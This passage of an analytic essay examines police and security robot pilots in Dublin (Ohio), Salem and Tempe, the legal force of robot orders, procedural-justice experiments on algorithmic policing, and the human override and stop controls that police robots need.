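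Páez also promised that the public could help name the robots, and Dexerto's *AI-powered "robo cops" are now patrolling Ohio* mentions a community vote before the city settled on "DubBot". The vote probably made some residents fonder of the robot, but it didn't let them reject it.

DubBot, a K5, started work on 25 July 2025, almost certainly only in the Rock Cress parking garage. Dexerto reports that it patrolled both the garage and a riverside park, and 404 Media puts it in a park. But Dublin City Council's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025) for 25 August place DubBot in the garage and describe a second robot, BridgeWalker, as planned for the park later that year. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reports that BridgeWalker never went into service.

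The robot had cameras on all sides and a button that connected people to emergency dispatchers. Its software could detect things the police had chosen to look for, and it then alerted a remote team that worked around the clock. The team could send the robot over to play a recorded message, as a sergeant explained in the City of Dublin's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 31 July. Officers would go to the garage only if that was not enough.

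A month after DubBot's launch, a council member asked how many encounters the robot had had and whether it was effective. The police had documented none yet and promised statistics for the next quarter. In nearly ten months, DubBot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. Knutsson reports that the city collected no other measures of its performance because the pilot was meant to test the robot before any expansion, although that is a reason to collect them.

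As a result, nobody can say whether the robot worked. Zero arrests could mean that it scared off every thief or that the garage had little crime anyway. The city had also installed gate arms and mirrors there, so even a clear fall in thefts would have been hard to attribute to DubBot.

The city ended the pilot on 12 May 2026 because the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs", a spokeswoman told Vugrincic. The pilot cost $67,548 after an expected refund.

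Dublin had a limited form of consent through its elected council. The council could have cut the robots from the budget, it questioned the police in public, and it could have voted the following year to spend the money on something else. But it approved the robots as one small item among many, and it never received the information it needed to decide whether to keep them. A robot that could detain people would need a separate vote, and the council would need to know what to measure before the robot arrived.

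### Salem, Oregon

Salem gave its residents less notice. On Friday 30 January 2026, the city announced that a Daxbot would start patrolling a downtown parking garage, the Pringle Parkade, the following Monday. The city's announcement, *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026), explains the reasons fairly well. Speed bumps had reduced only some of the trouble in the garage, installing recorded cameras would cost about $187,000, and the robot cost $12 an hour, around a third the price of a human guard. The money came from the city's facilities budget. The city did not ask residents in the notice whether they wanted the robot.

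Three robots arrived, each about three feet tall, with digital eyes that could turn into hearts. Two patrolled in shifts from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the third was a spare. When a robot detected a person, staff at Daxbot's base in Philomath, Oregon, began watching live. If the person was only walking to a car, the robot moved on. If staff saw vandalism or a party, they could call the city's security guards, or 911 for something serious. The robot could also play a recording that told people they were trespassing and must leave immediately.

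Residents who read the notice would have learned about the cameras and live monitoring, but not that the robots would record number plates and share data with the police, which 404 Media reports they did. A resident who agreed on the basis of the notice did not agree to the robots logging when she parked her car, and she might object to that even if she was happy for them to look out for vandals.

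The pilot ended in April, and a city spokeswoman cited a lack of further funding. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" since then, but he could not say whether this was a lingering effect of the robots or the result of traffic-calming devices. The city, like Dublin, had changed two things in the same garage and could not tell which had helped, though the robots may well have been worth their $12 an hour.

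### The maker's crime figures

A council without its own figures may rely on the manufacturer's. Knightscope claims that after its robot arrived in Huntington Park, California, in 2019, crime reports fell by 46 per cent and arrests rose by 27 per cent. National Geographic published the same figures in paid content about the company.

These percentages may be accurate even if the robot had no effect. A park with 13 crime reports one year and 7 the next has had a 46 per cent fall, which could happen because a few teenagers moved away. To measure the robot's effect, a city would need report counts for several years, along with figures for similar parks without a robot. The comparison is particularly important because the pandemic emptied many public places in 2020.

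Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that security robots are "more optics than results". That may be too harsh, because a visible robot could deter some people by looking official. But a council that votes for a robot because it expects crime to halve is basing its consent on an advertising claim.

### San Francisco's vote and the Dallas robot

The clearest public decision about police robots came in 2022, when San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed itself a week later.

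In this case the community could refuse, and it did. The supervisors knew what they were voting on, the question was specific, and residents could press them before any robot had hurt anyone. A supporter of the original policy could fairly say that a loud minority frightened the board into reversing it, though the supervisors could have held firm if they thought most voters agreed with them. The board can also change its mind again, and it should be able to, because consent is worth little if nobody can withdraw it.

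Dallas held no such vote before its police used a robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers in 2016. Many people would defend that decision. A city can't reasonably hold a public hearing during a standoff, which is a good reason to hold one beforehand. If a city has never discussed killing by robot, the decision falls to whichever commander first faces it, in an emergency where officers may already have died.

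The timing matters even more for a fixed, self-contained machine. In Dallas, a commander could have called off the robot at the last moment. If nobody can reach the machine, the public's last chance to refuse a particular use of force comes before the patrol begins.

### Do people do what a robot tells them?

People who consent to having a robot may not obey it. Obeying a robot means doing something because the robot told you to, which is different from taking its advice. A driver who follows a robot towards the exit of a smoke-filled garage already wants to get out, so her following it doesn't show that she would stop for it when she was in a hurry to leave.

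It is also hard to tell whether people who comply with a robot are obeying it or avoiding the human guard it can call. The Star's *Two robots are patrolling downtown parking garages in the US* (2024) reports that in two Denver garages, a robot that finds someone lingering counts down from five and then calls human security, so a person who leaves during the countdown could be doing either.

The best-known case of disobedience comes from Tempe, Arizona, where Daxbots patrolled a private business campus. One evening three men in their early twenties rode onto the property on electric boards, and two robots told them sternly that they were trespassing. The warning seems to have annoyed the men, who did not readily comply. Adam Pioth, a local bystander who was fond of the robots, had to talk them out of kicking the machines in the head. Phoenix New Times, which describes the scene, reports that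 everyone was smiling a few minutes later.

Pioth himself was not very obedient. He visited the campus dozens of times, smoked cannabis in front of a robot, hid from its cameras and put a sticker on it. Two of his videos together drew nine million views. 404 Media describes a video in which he outwits a robot that has ordered him to leave the premises.

Then two human police officers stopped him as he walked away from the campus. Somebody had accused him of trespassing and damaging the robots, which he denied. They told him not to return, and he said he would keep to the public path beside the property. He had ignored or played with the robots for months, but after one conversation with the police he at least planned to stay outside the boundary.

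This is only one case, and the man was unusually enthusiastic. The comparison is also imperfect, because the officers could arrest him and the robots could not. A human guard without the power of arrest might have had the same trouble. Still, the case suggests that people quickly learn what a robot can do to them. Someone may leave the first time a machine shouts at him to go, but he has probably stopped listening by the tenth time if there have never been any consequences.

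The design of the Daxbot may have made this worse. Its makers avoided anything threatening and modelled some of its gestures on the way dogs behave with people. That was a sensible way to make people accept it, but it is hard to feel commanded by a robot with hearts for eyes. A police force may find that making a robot welcome conflicts with getting people to obey it. A large, dark, faceless machine would probably clear a garage faster, but it would also bring more people to the council meeting to object.

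The Hangzhou traffic robots seem to get better results using only speech, if their maker's figures are right. Riders have a reason to listen because the robots can report them to the traffic police if they don't. In Salem and Denver, too, people had some reason to heed the robot because a human could turn up.

A robot with no link to the station can't rely on a guard's authority, because it can't call one. If the man with the phone refuses to lie down, the robot can repeat the order, give up, or use force. People would soon learn to ignore a robot that never used force, so the police would have a strong reason to let it use force. The milder robots in American garages avoid this problem only because they can call a guard.

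Force would presumably make people obey more often, but obedience is different from accepting a robot's legitimacy. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. A man who lies on the pavement only because a machine might grab him has not accepted its legitimacy, and he may get up and run as soon as the robot turns to face someone else. An observer who counted only how many people lay down could not tell how many of them accepted the robot's authority.

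### Can a robot give a lawful order?

In many places people can be punished for refusing a police officer's lawful order. Laws that protect robots don't settle whether people could be punished for refusing a robot's order. Police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man in 2017 for allegedly hitting a security robot, as Reisinger (2017) reported, but the law also protects property that has no authority over people, such as parked cars. A 2018 Arizona bill went a little further and gave autonomous robots the same rights as pedestrians, according to Phoenix New Times, but those rights don't include ordering other people off the pavement.

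Machines already give commands that bind people. A driver who runs a red light breaks the law even if no officer is nearby, because the legislature has given the light its force. The light shows everyone the same signal without assessing individuals. A landowner can likewise put up a sign telling people to keep out, and the Tempe robots' warning may have worked as a talking sign. A man who stays after such a warning may be guilty of trespass, but his offence is remaining on land where the owner doesn't want him, whether the warning came from a robot or a wooden sign. When an officer speaks through a remotely driven robot, as the police in Łódź do, the order is the officer's.

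The robot on the shopping street fits none of these. It has ordered one man to lie down in a public place where he has a right to stand. Laws against disobeying the police usually refer to an order from an officer, and no officer has given one. Unless the law changed, the man would probably commit no offence by staying on his feet, though he might still be wise to lie down.

If a police robot could enforce orders that were not legally binding, it could seize a man for refusing something he was legally free to refuse. A legislature would have to make the robot's orders binding or take away its power to enforce them.

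The argument for making robots' orders binding is that the law often expects people to obey first and argue later. Human officers make mistakes too, and an order based on a reasonable mistake can still be lawful. If everyone could ignore orders they believed were wrong, guilty people would ignore them too, including some who really were holding guns.

An officer's order is lawful partly because the officer had grounds for it, and a robot's grounds may be much weaker than its test results suggest. Suppose that one in every thousand dark objects people take out on the street is a gun, and that the robot recognises 95 per cent of guns but mistakes 1 per cent of other objects for guns. Out of 100,000 objects, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 guns and raise false alarms over 999 of the other 99,900 objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 orders, or about 9 per cent, would be directed at someone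 with a gun. People would soon stop giving the benefit of the doubt to an officer who was wrong that often. These figures are invented, but the problem arises wherever guns are rare and phones are common.

The robot could give fewer mistaken orders by checking a second time, or by giving orders only when it was nearly certain, though it would then miss more guns. A legislature could require evidence from street patrols that most of the robot's orders are justified before allowing anyone to be punished for refusing them. It would also have to make sure that people could tell the robot belonged to the police, because someone who has been shouted at by a private robot in a car park for a year might reasonably assume that a police robot has no authority either.

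Under a simpler rule, an order from a robot with a working link could count as a request until a human officer has looked at the pictures and repeated the order. Only refusing the officer would be an offence. The check would take a few seconds, which could matter a great deal if a man has a real gun, so the police might reasonably want an exception that lets the robot block his path in the meantime.

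A self-contained robot has no officer who can repeat its order, so the safest course is to punish people only for what they were actually doing, not for disobeying the robot. Prosecutors can still charge someone who was carrying a gun illegally with that offense, and they lose little by not adding a disobedience charge. Allowing that charge could mean punishing someone who was only holding a phone because they didn't believe a robot that mistook it for a gun.

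## Fairness when a machine decides

Procedural justice theory explains why people accept an authority as legitimate instead of merely obeying it out of fear. The American psychologist Tom Tyler developed it from research on people's dealings with police and courts. He argued that people judge an authority by how it reaches a decision, often more than by whether the decision suits them. For example, a driver may accept a fine from an officer who listened to her more readily than a warning from one who sneered at her.

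### What makes a decision feel fair

The theory has four elements. People want a chance to give their side before the authority decides, which researchers call voice. They want neutrality, meaning decisions based on facts and on rules that apply to everyone. They want respect, and they want to believe that the authority's motives are trustworthy, so that even a bad decision looks like an honest attempt to do right by them.

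Each element supports legitimacy differently. Voice lets the driver correct a mistake and shows her that her account matters. Neutrality assures her that the next driver would have got the same ticket. Motives matter most when something goes wrong, because people give a decision-maker the benefit of the doubt if they think it has their interests in mind, as Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues explain in *Artificial fairness?* (2021). Respect concerns belonging. The police represent a community or a nation, and an officer who treats somebody decently signals that that person is a member in good standing, according to Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues in *‘To whom am I speaking?’* (2025).

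Studies of policing regularly find that these judgements affect people's responses more than distributive justice does, which is how fairly the police share out stops, fines and protection among social groups. Hobson and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that people rarely see how the police treat anyone else. A driver who is stopped courteously may therefore conclude that the police are fair in general.

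Someone who feels that the police treated her fairly could be wrong. An officer can be polite to every driver he stops and still stop mostly Black drivers. Procedural justice theory predicts whether people will feel fairly treated, so a police force needs separate evidence on whether it treated them fairly. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in surveys, because someone who already trusts the police will probably remember the same stop as fairer than someone who doesn't.

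### The four elements on the shopping street

A robot with a fixed model should do best on neutrality, because it applies the same model on every shift, however rude the person it is dealing with. The police can also publish its error rate, which they can hardly do for a constable's judgement.

The robot will probably do worst on voice, unless its designers wrote a rule for what people say to it. Such a rule could have the robot recognise the word "phone", ask the man to turn the screen towards it, and classify a new image. This would give him some influence over the result, which is the practical part of voice. But he may not feel heard, because no person has listened to him.

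Residents should have a chance to discuss beforehand, at a public meeting, what the robot should do when someone disputes its judgement, but this won't help a person whose situation nobody thought to raise.

Respect is harder to assess. A robot can be polite to everyone and never lose its temper, but Bradford and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because feeling respected seems to require someone capable of respect. They cite research in which people found automated traffic enforcement less fair than human enforcement, even where it was more accurate, apparently because the automated system treated them as suspects and did nothing to affirm their standing. But they also cite a study of airport security in which technology made the checks seem fairer. The two findings may be compatible, because a traveller who walks through the same scanner as everyone else has less reason to feel singled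 out than someone a robot picks from a crowd.

A robot has no motives, so people have to judge the motives of whoever sent it. There is some evidence that they do. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each respondent read that either the local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool, either to predict where crime was likely or to review cases for officer misconduct. Half the versions added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

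On a five-point scale, respondents trusted the sheriff 0.27 points more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly. This difference is 0.24 of a standard deviation, which means the average person who read about the sheriff was more trusting than roughly 59 per cent of those who read about the FBI. The preference was strongest among Republicans, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff very slightly less than the FBI. Support for the tool itself was nearly the same, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both a little below neutral.

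More worryingly, respondents did not react to the warning about expertise. The quality of a sealed robot depends on the competence of the people who tested it, so a public that overlooks that competence might trust a well-liked local force with a machine the force cannot properly check. However, the experiment did not compare AI with a human decision-maker, so it cannot show whether people find AI or human decisions fairer.

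### The case for the machine

The argument that a robot would be fairer than an officer goes roughly as follows.

1. A fixed rule treats like cases alike.
2. The machine has no fear, fatigue or prejudice.
3. When police decisions are unfair, it is mostly because officers are inconsistent, frightened, tired or prejudiced.
4. Therefore the machine decides more fairly than an officer.

People who make this argument often leave out the third step, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

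Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, defend robots as a way to reform the police. They begin with killings by American officers, including that of Roger Fortson, a 23-year-old airman. By their account, sheriff's deputies in Florida went to the wrong apartment in May 2024, and Fortson opened the door with a gun pointed at the floor. The deputies shot him six times before telling him to drop it. Hamilton and Shackelford reason that such misconduct happens face to face, so fewer face-to-face encounters should reduce it. They credit robots with "inherent technological objectivity" and think that, if properly managed, robots could reduce racial bias and abuse. They also warn that robots could enable new kinds of abuse, and they offer 25 recommendations for a model regulation. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) extends this argument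 beyond the United States.

The argument about fear is persuasive. An officer at a door may believe he has half a second to live, but if a robot waits too long, its police force has to pay for repairs. The force can therefore tell a robot to wait in situations where it could not reasonably ask an officer to. Waiting can still endanger bystanders, so this advantage is largest when only the robot is at risk.

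Hamilton and Shackelford also describe a case in Mountain View, California, where residents reported a man brandishing a knife. The police sent up drones, the video showed no visible weapon on him, and officers resolved the situation without force. The officers benefited from distance, time and a better view, which a remotely controlled drone provides, so the case supports using robots but gives no particular reason to let them decide alone.

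Robots might also increase the number of encounters, as the large volume of warnings in Hangzhou suggests. A police force that replaced one officer with five cheap robots could make fewer face-to-face stops but give the public far more orders, some of them mistaken.

A police robot does not get tired, although a dirty lens can also make it less reliable. It has no prejudice of its own, but its model can reproduce other people's. Hobson and colleagues note that an algorithm trained on historical data can carry past discrimination into its predictions. If engineers trained the robot to recognise threats using ten years of officers' reports, it would learn which people those officers found threatening, and freezing the model would keep that prejudice unchanged.

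The first premise depends on which cases count as alike. Two men holding the same kind of phone are alike to us, but if one stands in shadow, his image will differ and the model may mistake his phone for a gun. The robot would then treat the two men differently, even if it always classifies identical images the same way. Testers can and should look for such failures before police deploy the robot, especially where lighting or clothing might make it less accurate for one group than for another.

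### One speed limit, four programs

Even a perfectly consistent machine needs someone to turn the law into software. Suppose a city asks four programmers to automate the same speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Each receives the same invented recording of one car's speed, with a reading every second. The car exceeded 30 for a total of 90 seconds over six separate stretches. It exceeded 35 in only one of them, for 20 seconds.

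| What the program does | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Issues a ticket for every reading above 30 | 90 |
| Issues a ticket for every stretch above 30 | 6 |
| Issues a ticket for every stretch above 35 | 1 |
| Issues a ticket only if a stretch above 35 lasts 30 seconds | 0 |

All four programs treat like cases alike, and none is biased against anyone. Yet the driver could owe anywhere from zero to 90 fines, depending on which programmer the city hired. The law's wording rules out very little. A programmer who reads it literally could defend even the 90-ticket program, which is absurd mainly because we know nobody would want it.

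Human officers decide by habit how much speeding to tolerate, and few would stop a driver who went just over the limit for one second. With cameras, somebody has to choose a margin. The speed cameras that Streetsblog NYC describes in *Support for Camera Enforcement Increases When Put in Racial Justice Context* (2022) fine only drivers who go more than 10 miles per hour over the limit. That margin is a policy, even if it first appears as a number in a technician's file.

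The robot on the shopping street also needs such a number, for how sure it must be before it treats an object as a gun. In the earlier invented example, only about 9 per cent of its 1,094 orders went to someone with a gun. Suppose the designers make it more cautious, so that it recognises 70 per cent of guns instead of 95 per cent, but mistakes only 0.1 per cent of other objects for guns instead of 1 per cent. For the same 100,000 objects, it would give about 170 orders, and 70 of them, or 41 per cent, would go to someone with a gun. About 900 fewer people would receive a mistaken order, but the robot would miss 30 guns instead of five.

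Neither setting is neutral. A shopkeeper who fears robbery and a student who carries a black phone could reasonably disagree about which is fairer, and more testing would not settle the disagreement. Because the threshold determines how many innocent people will have to lie on the ground, an elected council should choose it in public, after seeing figures like these, rather than leave the choice to the manufacturer.

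### Neutral machines on unequal streets

Even if the rule is sensible and the model is equally accurate for everybody, some people can suffer more of its mistakes than others, because a robot can only make mistakes where it patrols. If people on each of two streets take out 1,000 phones and other harmless dark objects a night, a robot with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would wrongly confront ten people a night on whichever street it patrols. If the police send it to one street six nights a week and to the other for one night, there would be 60 mistaken confrontations a week on the first and ten on the second. Isaacs and colleagues warn that disparities in where police deploy robots may deepen racial inequality.

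Traffic cameras offer some evidence. *The Policy of Enforcement*, an American study, matched citations from red-light cameras to census data. Minorities received a disproportionate number of citations relative to the population around the junction, but the racial make-up of the violators was consistent with that of the neighbourhoods where they lived. The most likely explanation is that people drive through junctions far from home, so nearby residents are the wrong comparison group.

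This is modestly good news about the cameras, since nothing in it suggests that they picked out drivers by race. But it doesn't show whether the city put them at the right junctions. *Racial Bias in Automated Traffic Law Enforcement and the Price of Unjustness*, a case study, cites a January 2022 ProPublica report headlined "Chicago's 'race-neutral' traffic cameras ticket Black and Latino drivers the most". A pattern like Chicago's could arise from where the cameras stand, from wide roads that encourage speeding in some neighbourhoods, or from real differences in driving. The city would bear little responsibility only in the last case.

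A police force can at least study this kind of unfairness easily. A robot can log every order it gives, with the time and place, and a researcher can compare streets within days. Officers' informal warnings often leave no record. People who now judge the police from one polite or rude stop could look at the whole pattern if the force publishes the logs.

### Experiments with officers and algorithms

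The public may disagree with the experts about which decisions are fair, and several experiments have measured the public's views. In November 2020, Hobson and colleagues recruited 642 UK residents through Prolific and had each read one of eight short stories. In half of the stories, a police sergeant decides to stop and search some suspicious men. In the others, an inspector decides to send extra officers to a crime hotspot, which leaves fewer for other areas. The officer uses either experience or an algorithm. The decision either succeeds (the search turns up items useful for committing a crime, or crime in the hotspot falls by 16 per cent) or achieves nothing.

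Hobson and colleagues write in their abstract that people see a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it. Their overall results do not support this, because the average difference in perceived fairness was small enough that it could be due to chance. Participants did trust the algorithm's decisions less, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but only in the hotspot story. In the stop-and-search story, which is much closer to a robot confronting a man on the street, they trusted the two kinds of decision almost equally and rated the algorithm very slightly fairer.

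Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial disparities in stop and search and may therefore be more open to a machine there. This is plausible, although the experiment did not test it and 80 per cent of the participants were white. The result is also hard to apply to robots, because a human sergeant carried out the search in every version and participants were rating his decision. They may have assumed that he would ignore a bad suggestion from the algorithm, which nobody can do when a robot decides alone.

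The outcome mattered more than the method. Participants trusted successful decisions more than unsuccessful ones by over half a standard deviation, and considered them fairer by over a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in fairness is odd, because finding something does not make a search less biased. The sergeant knew the same amount about what the men had in their pockets in both stories. People would probably judge the robot the same way. If the dark object had turned out to be a gun, many who now think the order outrageous would call it fair.

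Among participants who read about the algorithm, those whose story ended well were also more supportive of police algorithms in general, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This seemed to be entirely because they trusted the decision more and saw it as fairer. A police force could exploit this by publicising its robot's best arrests, so a rise in public support after a few dramatic successes would be poor evidence that the robot is fair.

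Bradford and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the machine itself. In September 2023 they showed 640 people in the UK an online chat in which a woman reports either graffiti or a burglary to the police. Half read that she was talking to a human called Robin, and half to a chatbot called Bobbybot. The words were otherwise the same. Later in the chat, the police either promised to send an officer as soon as possible or only recorded the information.

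Participants thought Robin treated Jane more fairly than Bobbybot did, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. They also judged the outcome fairer when it came from Robin, and were more likely to say he had clearly explained what the police would do. In the graffiti story, they rated the outcome about as highly when Robin only took down the details as when Bobbybot sent an officer. The preference for a human was no stronger for burglary than for graffiti, although the researchers had expected it to be stronger for more serious crimes.

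They had also expected the chatbot to seem more neutral, but they report no significant difference in their abstract. Yet participants were significantly more likely to say that the police based their decision on the facts when Robin was the operator. This is a problem for a police force that hopes to win people over with a robot's neutrality, because even if the robot is neutral, people may still give the credit to a human who says exactly the same thing.

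The true gap may be somewhat smaller than 0.32. Of the 320 participants who read about Robin, 65 thought he was a machine, and Bradford and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. Nobody in the Bobbybot group thought Bobbybot was human. If those 65 found Robin's messages stiff and mechanical, leaving them out would have raised his average.

### Would a hearing help?

Programming a police robot to hear people out does not seem to be enough to close this gap. In the experiment, Jane gave the same account to both operators and received the same replies, but participants still rated the human higher.

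A hearing from a machine may still be worth having. Participants who thought the police had treated Jane fairly also tended to think the outcome fair, and this link was about as strong for the chatbot as for the human. People evidently notice how a machine treats someone, even if they give it less credit. To measure how much a hearing helps, researchers would need to add versions in which each operator cuts Jane off before she has finished. They could then see whether a machine that lets her finish does better than a human who doesn't. If it did, there would be a good reason for the shopping-street robot to ask the man what he is holding, besides the chance that his answer would correct its mistake.

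The result is also hard to apply to police encounters on the street. Jane was a victim who had asked the police for help, and she may have wanted sympathy. A suspect may care more about getting home unharmed, and for him the absence of an officer could be the best thing about the machine.

### When people prefer the machine

Miller and Keiser (2021) asked when people would rather have a machine enforce the law. In their December 2019 experiment, 116 Black and 278 white participants read an invented news story about a city choosing between posting a police officer at a troublesome junction and installing a red-light camera. Some participants saw a photograph of two Black officers with the story, and others saw one of two white officers. Université Laval summarises the experiment in *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*.

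Among Black participants, 43 per cent preferred the camera when the officers in the photograph were Black, and 59 per cent when they were white. On a measure that also included fairness, the figures were 45 and 69 per cent. The photograph made no significant difference to white participants. The groups were small, however. If the Black participants were split evenly between the photographs, the difference between 43 and 59 per cent is about nine people.

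The participants' worries about searches, which a camera cannot carry out, help to explain the preference. Of the Black participants who saw white officers, 36 per cent ranked the likelihood of a search among the two most important considerations in judging fairness, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw Black officers. *Black and Blue* (2023) provides similar evidence from an experiment about speeding, in which neither the expected cost of a ticket nor attitudes to risk could explain why Black and white participants chose different speeds. One explanation is that the Black participants expected an encounter with an officer to harm them in ways besides the fine. The racial gap in this expected harm was largest where the police department did not reflect the population.

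Part of the appeal of a red-light camera is that it can't search or restrain anyone. Someone who prefers a camera to an officer because she fears a search may not prefer a robot that can grab her arm. None of these experiments included a robot that could restrain people.

The preference for machines also depends on how bad the human alternative is. Black participants supported the camera less when they pictured Black officers, so a city could presumably reduce the demand for machines by recruiting officers who look more like its residents. Recruitment would take years, far longer than installing a camera, but it would improve the encounters that a camera can't replace.

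### The driver on the way to hospital

Neutrality means applying the same rule to everyone, but people sometimes want an exception. If an officer stops a speeding car and finds a woman in labour on the back seat, he will probably not write a ticket, and he may escort the car with his siren on. A speed camera at the same spot would record 52 in a 30 zone and send a fine.

Legislators did not intend to punish this driver, but they could not list every good excuse in advance, so officers use their discretion in cases the law does not anticipate. Programmers could add an exception for medical emergencies, but the machine would then need a way to recognise one. Many speeding drivers would falsely claim to be on their way to a birth if the machine took their word for it, and requiring proof would delay those who were telling the truth.

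A speed camera's lack of discretion matters less than it seems. The fine arrives a week later, the driver replies with a letter from the hospital, and an official cancels the fine. The official exercises the same discretion as a police officer would at the roadside, but later and with better evidence. The driver has to pay for a stamp and put up with some irritation, which may be fair if the limit is enforced equally against everyone else.

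That solution fails when the machine uses force, because an official cannot undo a broken wrist the way he can cancel a fine. When a robot in a shopping street orders people to lie down, a teenager may be too frightened to move, a deaf woman may keep walking because she has not heard the order, and a man with dementia may walk towards the robot to see what it is. If the software treats everyone who has not lain down within ten seconds as resisting, it will treat all three like a robber who refuses.

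A good officer would notice the trembling or try a gesture, although Fortson's case shows that officers do not always do so. Designers can also anticipate some of these people. They could make the robot fairer by having it display its order in writing, repeat it in several languages, and keep its distance from anyone with empty hands. But a robot whose behavior is fixed will mistreat a person nobody anticipated every time it meets them.

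This is also a reason not to dismiss people's distrust of algorithms as a mistake. Hobson and colleagues attribute that distrust partly to the false expectation that an algorithm's errors are systematic and irreparable. Engineers can correct the errors in many systems. But if a robot's behavior is fixed and nobody can adjust it remotely, the expectation is accurate for as long as the robot stays on the street.

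### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Discretion also allows bias. The officer who lets the hospital driver go may be readier to believe a driver who reminds him of his brother. Streetsblog NYC cites studies in which American police were 40 per cent more likely to stop a Black driver than a white one. A higher rate of stops could have several causes, but comparing day with night helps to separate them. *Support for Camera Enforcement Increases When Put in Racial Justice Context* (Streetsblog California, 2022) quotes a text reporting that drivers of different races are equally likely to be stopped after dark, but that racial gaps appear in daylight, when officers can see who is driving. If differences in driving explained the whole gap, it should not depend so much on the light.

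In an experiment on public opinion, some participants read a plain description of speed and red-light cameras, and others also read about racial bias in traffic stops. Support for the cameras was higher among those who had read about the bias. In the same project, Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* puts support for cameras at 78 per cent among people who agreed that racial profiling occurs, and at 61 per cent among the few who strongly approved of profiling. Many people seem to understand the argument for consistency and apply it where they think officers are abusing their discretion.

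The reply is a strong argument against relying on officers' mercy, because occasional leniency is a poor defence of unequal treatment. If officers let off half of the white drivers they stop with a warning, but only 30 per cent of the Black drivers who did the same thing, they would fine 50 of every 100 white drivers and 70 of every 100 Black drivers.

A machine can remove the racial gap without removing leniency. A camera that fined all 200 drivers would close the gap but make both groups worse off, so it is not necessarily the best alternative. The city could close the gap just as completely by having the camera send everyone a warning for a first offence. Bias enters when officers personally judge who deserves leniency, whereas a machine can offer leniency to everyone on the same terms.

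Some personal judgement remains when a robot replaces an officer, because somebody still chooses the thresholds, exceptions and patrol routes, and that person can be prejudiced too. But these choices are made in advance and in writing, so others can check them. Testers could also stage the same scene 500 times with actors of different races and count how often the robot gave an order. A robot whose software hasn't changed will behave on the street as it did in the test, at least in the same conditions, whereas an officer who knew about the test would behave better than usual during it.

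For minor penalties that an official can later cancel, these advantages probably make a well-tested machine fairer than an officer, even if people are slow to see it that way. The case is much weaker for physical force, because a rule that lacks a needed exception causes harm immediately. The robot would have to be generous there, and might give everyone who does not comply a second look from another angle, a second order in a different form and half a minute to respond. The frightened teenager and the deaf woman would then have a better chance of going home unhurt. A man with a real gun would too, but he would also have half a minute to use it. A police force that adopts such a rule should tell the people on that street about both the benefit and the risk.

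## Override when the machine cannot be reached

A robot that waits half a minute before using force gives people time to correct its mistake, but only if someone is able to override it. Override means that a human stops or replaces a machine's decision before or while it takes effect. People often discuss it as part of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. A police force buying a robot needs more detail than this phrase provides. Roff and Moyes (2016) observe in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that the phrase mostly described a threshold of necessary control, and that people had left the details open to encourage agreement.

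People can have five separate powers over a police robot. They can set limits before deployment, such as which streets it may patrol. They can approve an act before the robot carries it out, stop the act while it is happening, or reverse it afterwards, for example by releasing a man the robot has detained. They can also change the rule the robot follows, which affects future cases but doesn't help the man it is already holding.

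The table shows which powers remain for four kinds of robot. The self-contained robots in it have no radio.

| Power | Connected and adjustable | Connected and fixed | Self-contained, with a local stop | Self-contained, without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits before deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve an act | Yes, remotely | Yes, remotely | No, unless an officer walks beside it | No |
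| Stop an act | Yes, remotely | Yes, remotely | Yes, by someone within reach | Only by overpowering the robot |
| Reverse an act | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Adjust the rule | Yes, remotely | Only out of service | Only out of service | Only out of service |

Reversal is always partial, because nobody can undo an injury.

If a police force locks a robot's model against changes but keeps its link to the robot, it loses only the power to adjust the rule remotely. An operator can still stop the robot. The force loses much more control if it cuts the link, especially if the robot has no stop button either.

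If the force fears intruders, it could replace a full link with a simple receiver, separate from the computer that runs the model, that can only shut down the robot's arm on a coded signal. An intruder who stole the code could halt every robot in the city but could not make them mistakenly see guns in people's hands. The signal would not reach some basements, so the robot would still need a button.

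### Limits set before the patrol

Limits on area, time and permitted acts work for every robot in the table, because they take effect without anyone having to reach the machine.

The most reliable limits are physical. A robot with no arm can't grab anyone, even if its software fails. Limits in software are more flexible but less dependable. A robot that uses satellite positioning to stay within four streets may lose its position between tall buildings, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it does when that happens, and the cautious choice is to have it stop moving.

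Legislatures can forbid an act outright. Isaacs and colleagues wrote in 2023 that federal aviation rules prohibited armed drones in the United States, but that there was very little regulation of police robots on the ground.

Time limits are probably more useful than they sound, because they work without a radio. Suppose a robot has an onboard clock, and its authority to restrain people expires after 24 hours unless an officer turns a key in its back. The police could then withdraw that authority from every robot in the city by not turning the keys, and a robot that went missing would lose it within a day.

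If the robot wrongly stops a man on a permitted street, during permitted hours and with permitted force, these limits do not help him, and he needs someone to stop the robot.

### What a stop button has to do

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a control that works with a single human action and overrides whatever else the machine is doing. The control is usually a red button on a yellow background. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to start it again deliberately.

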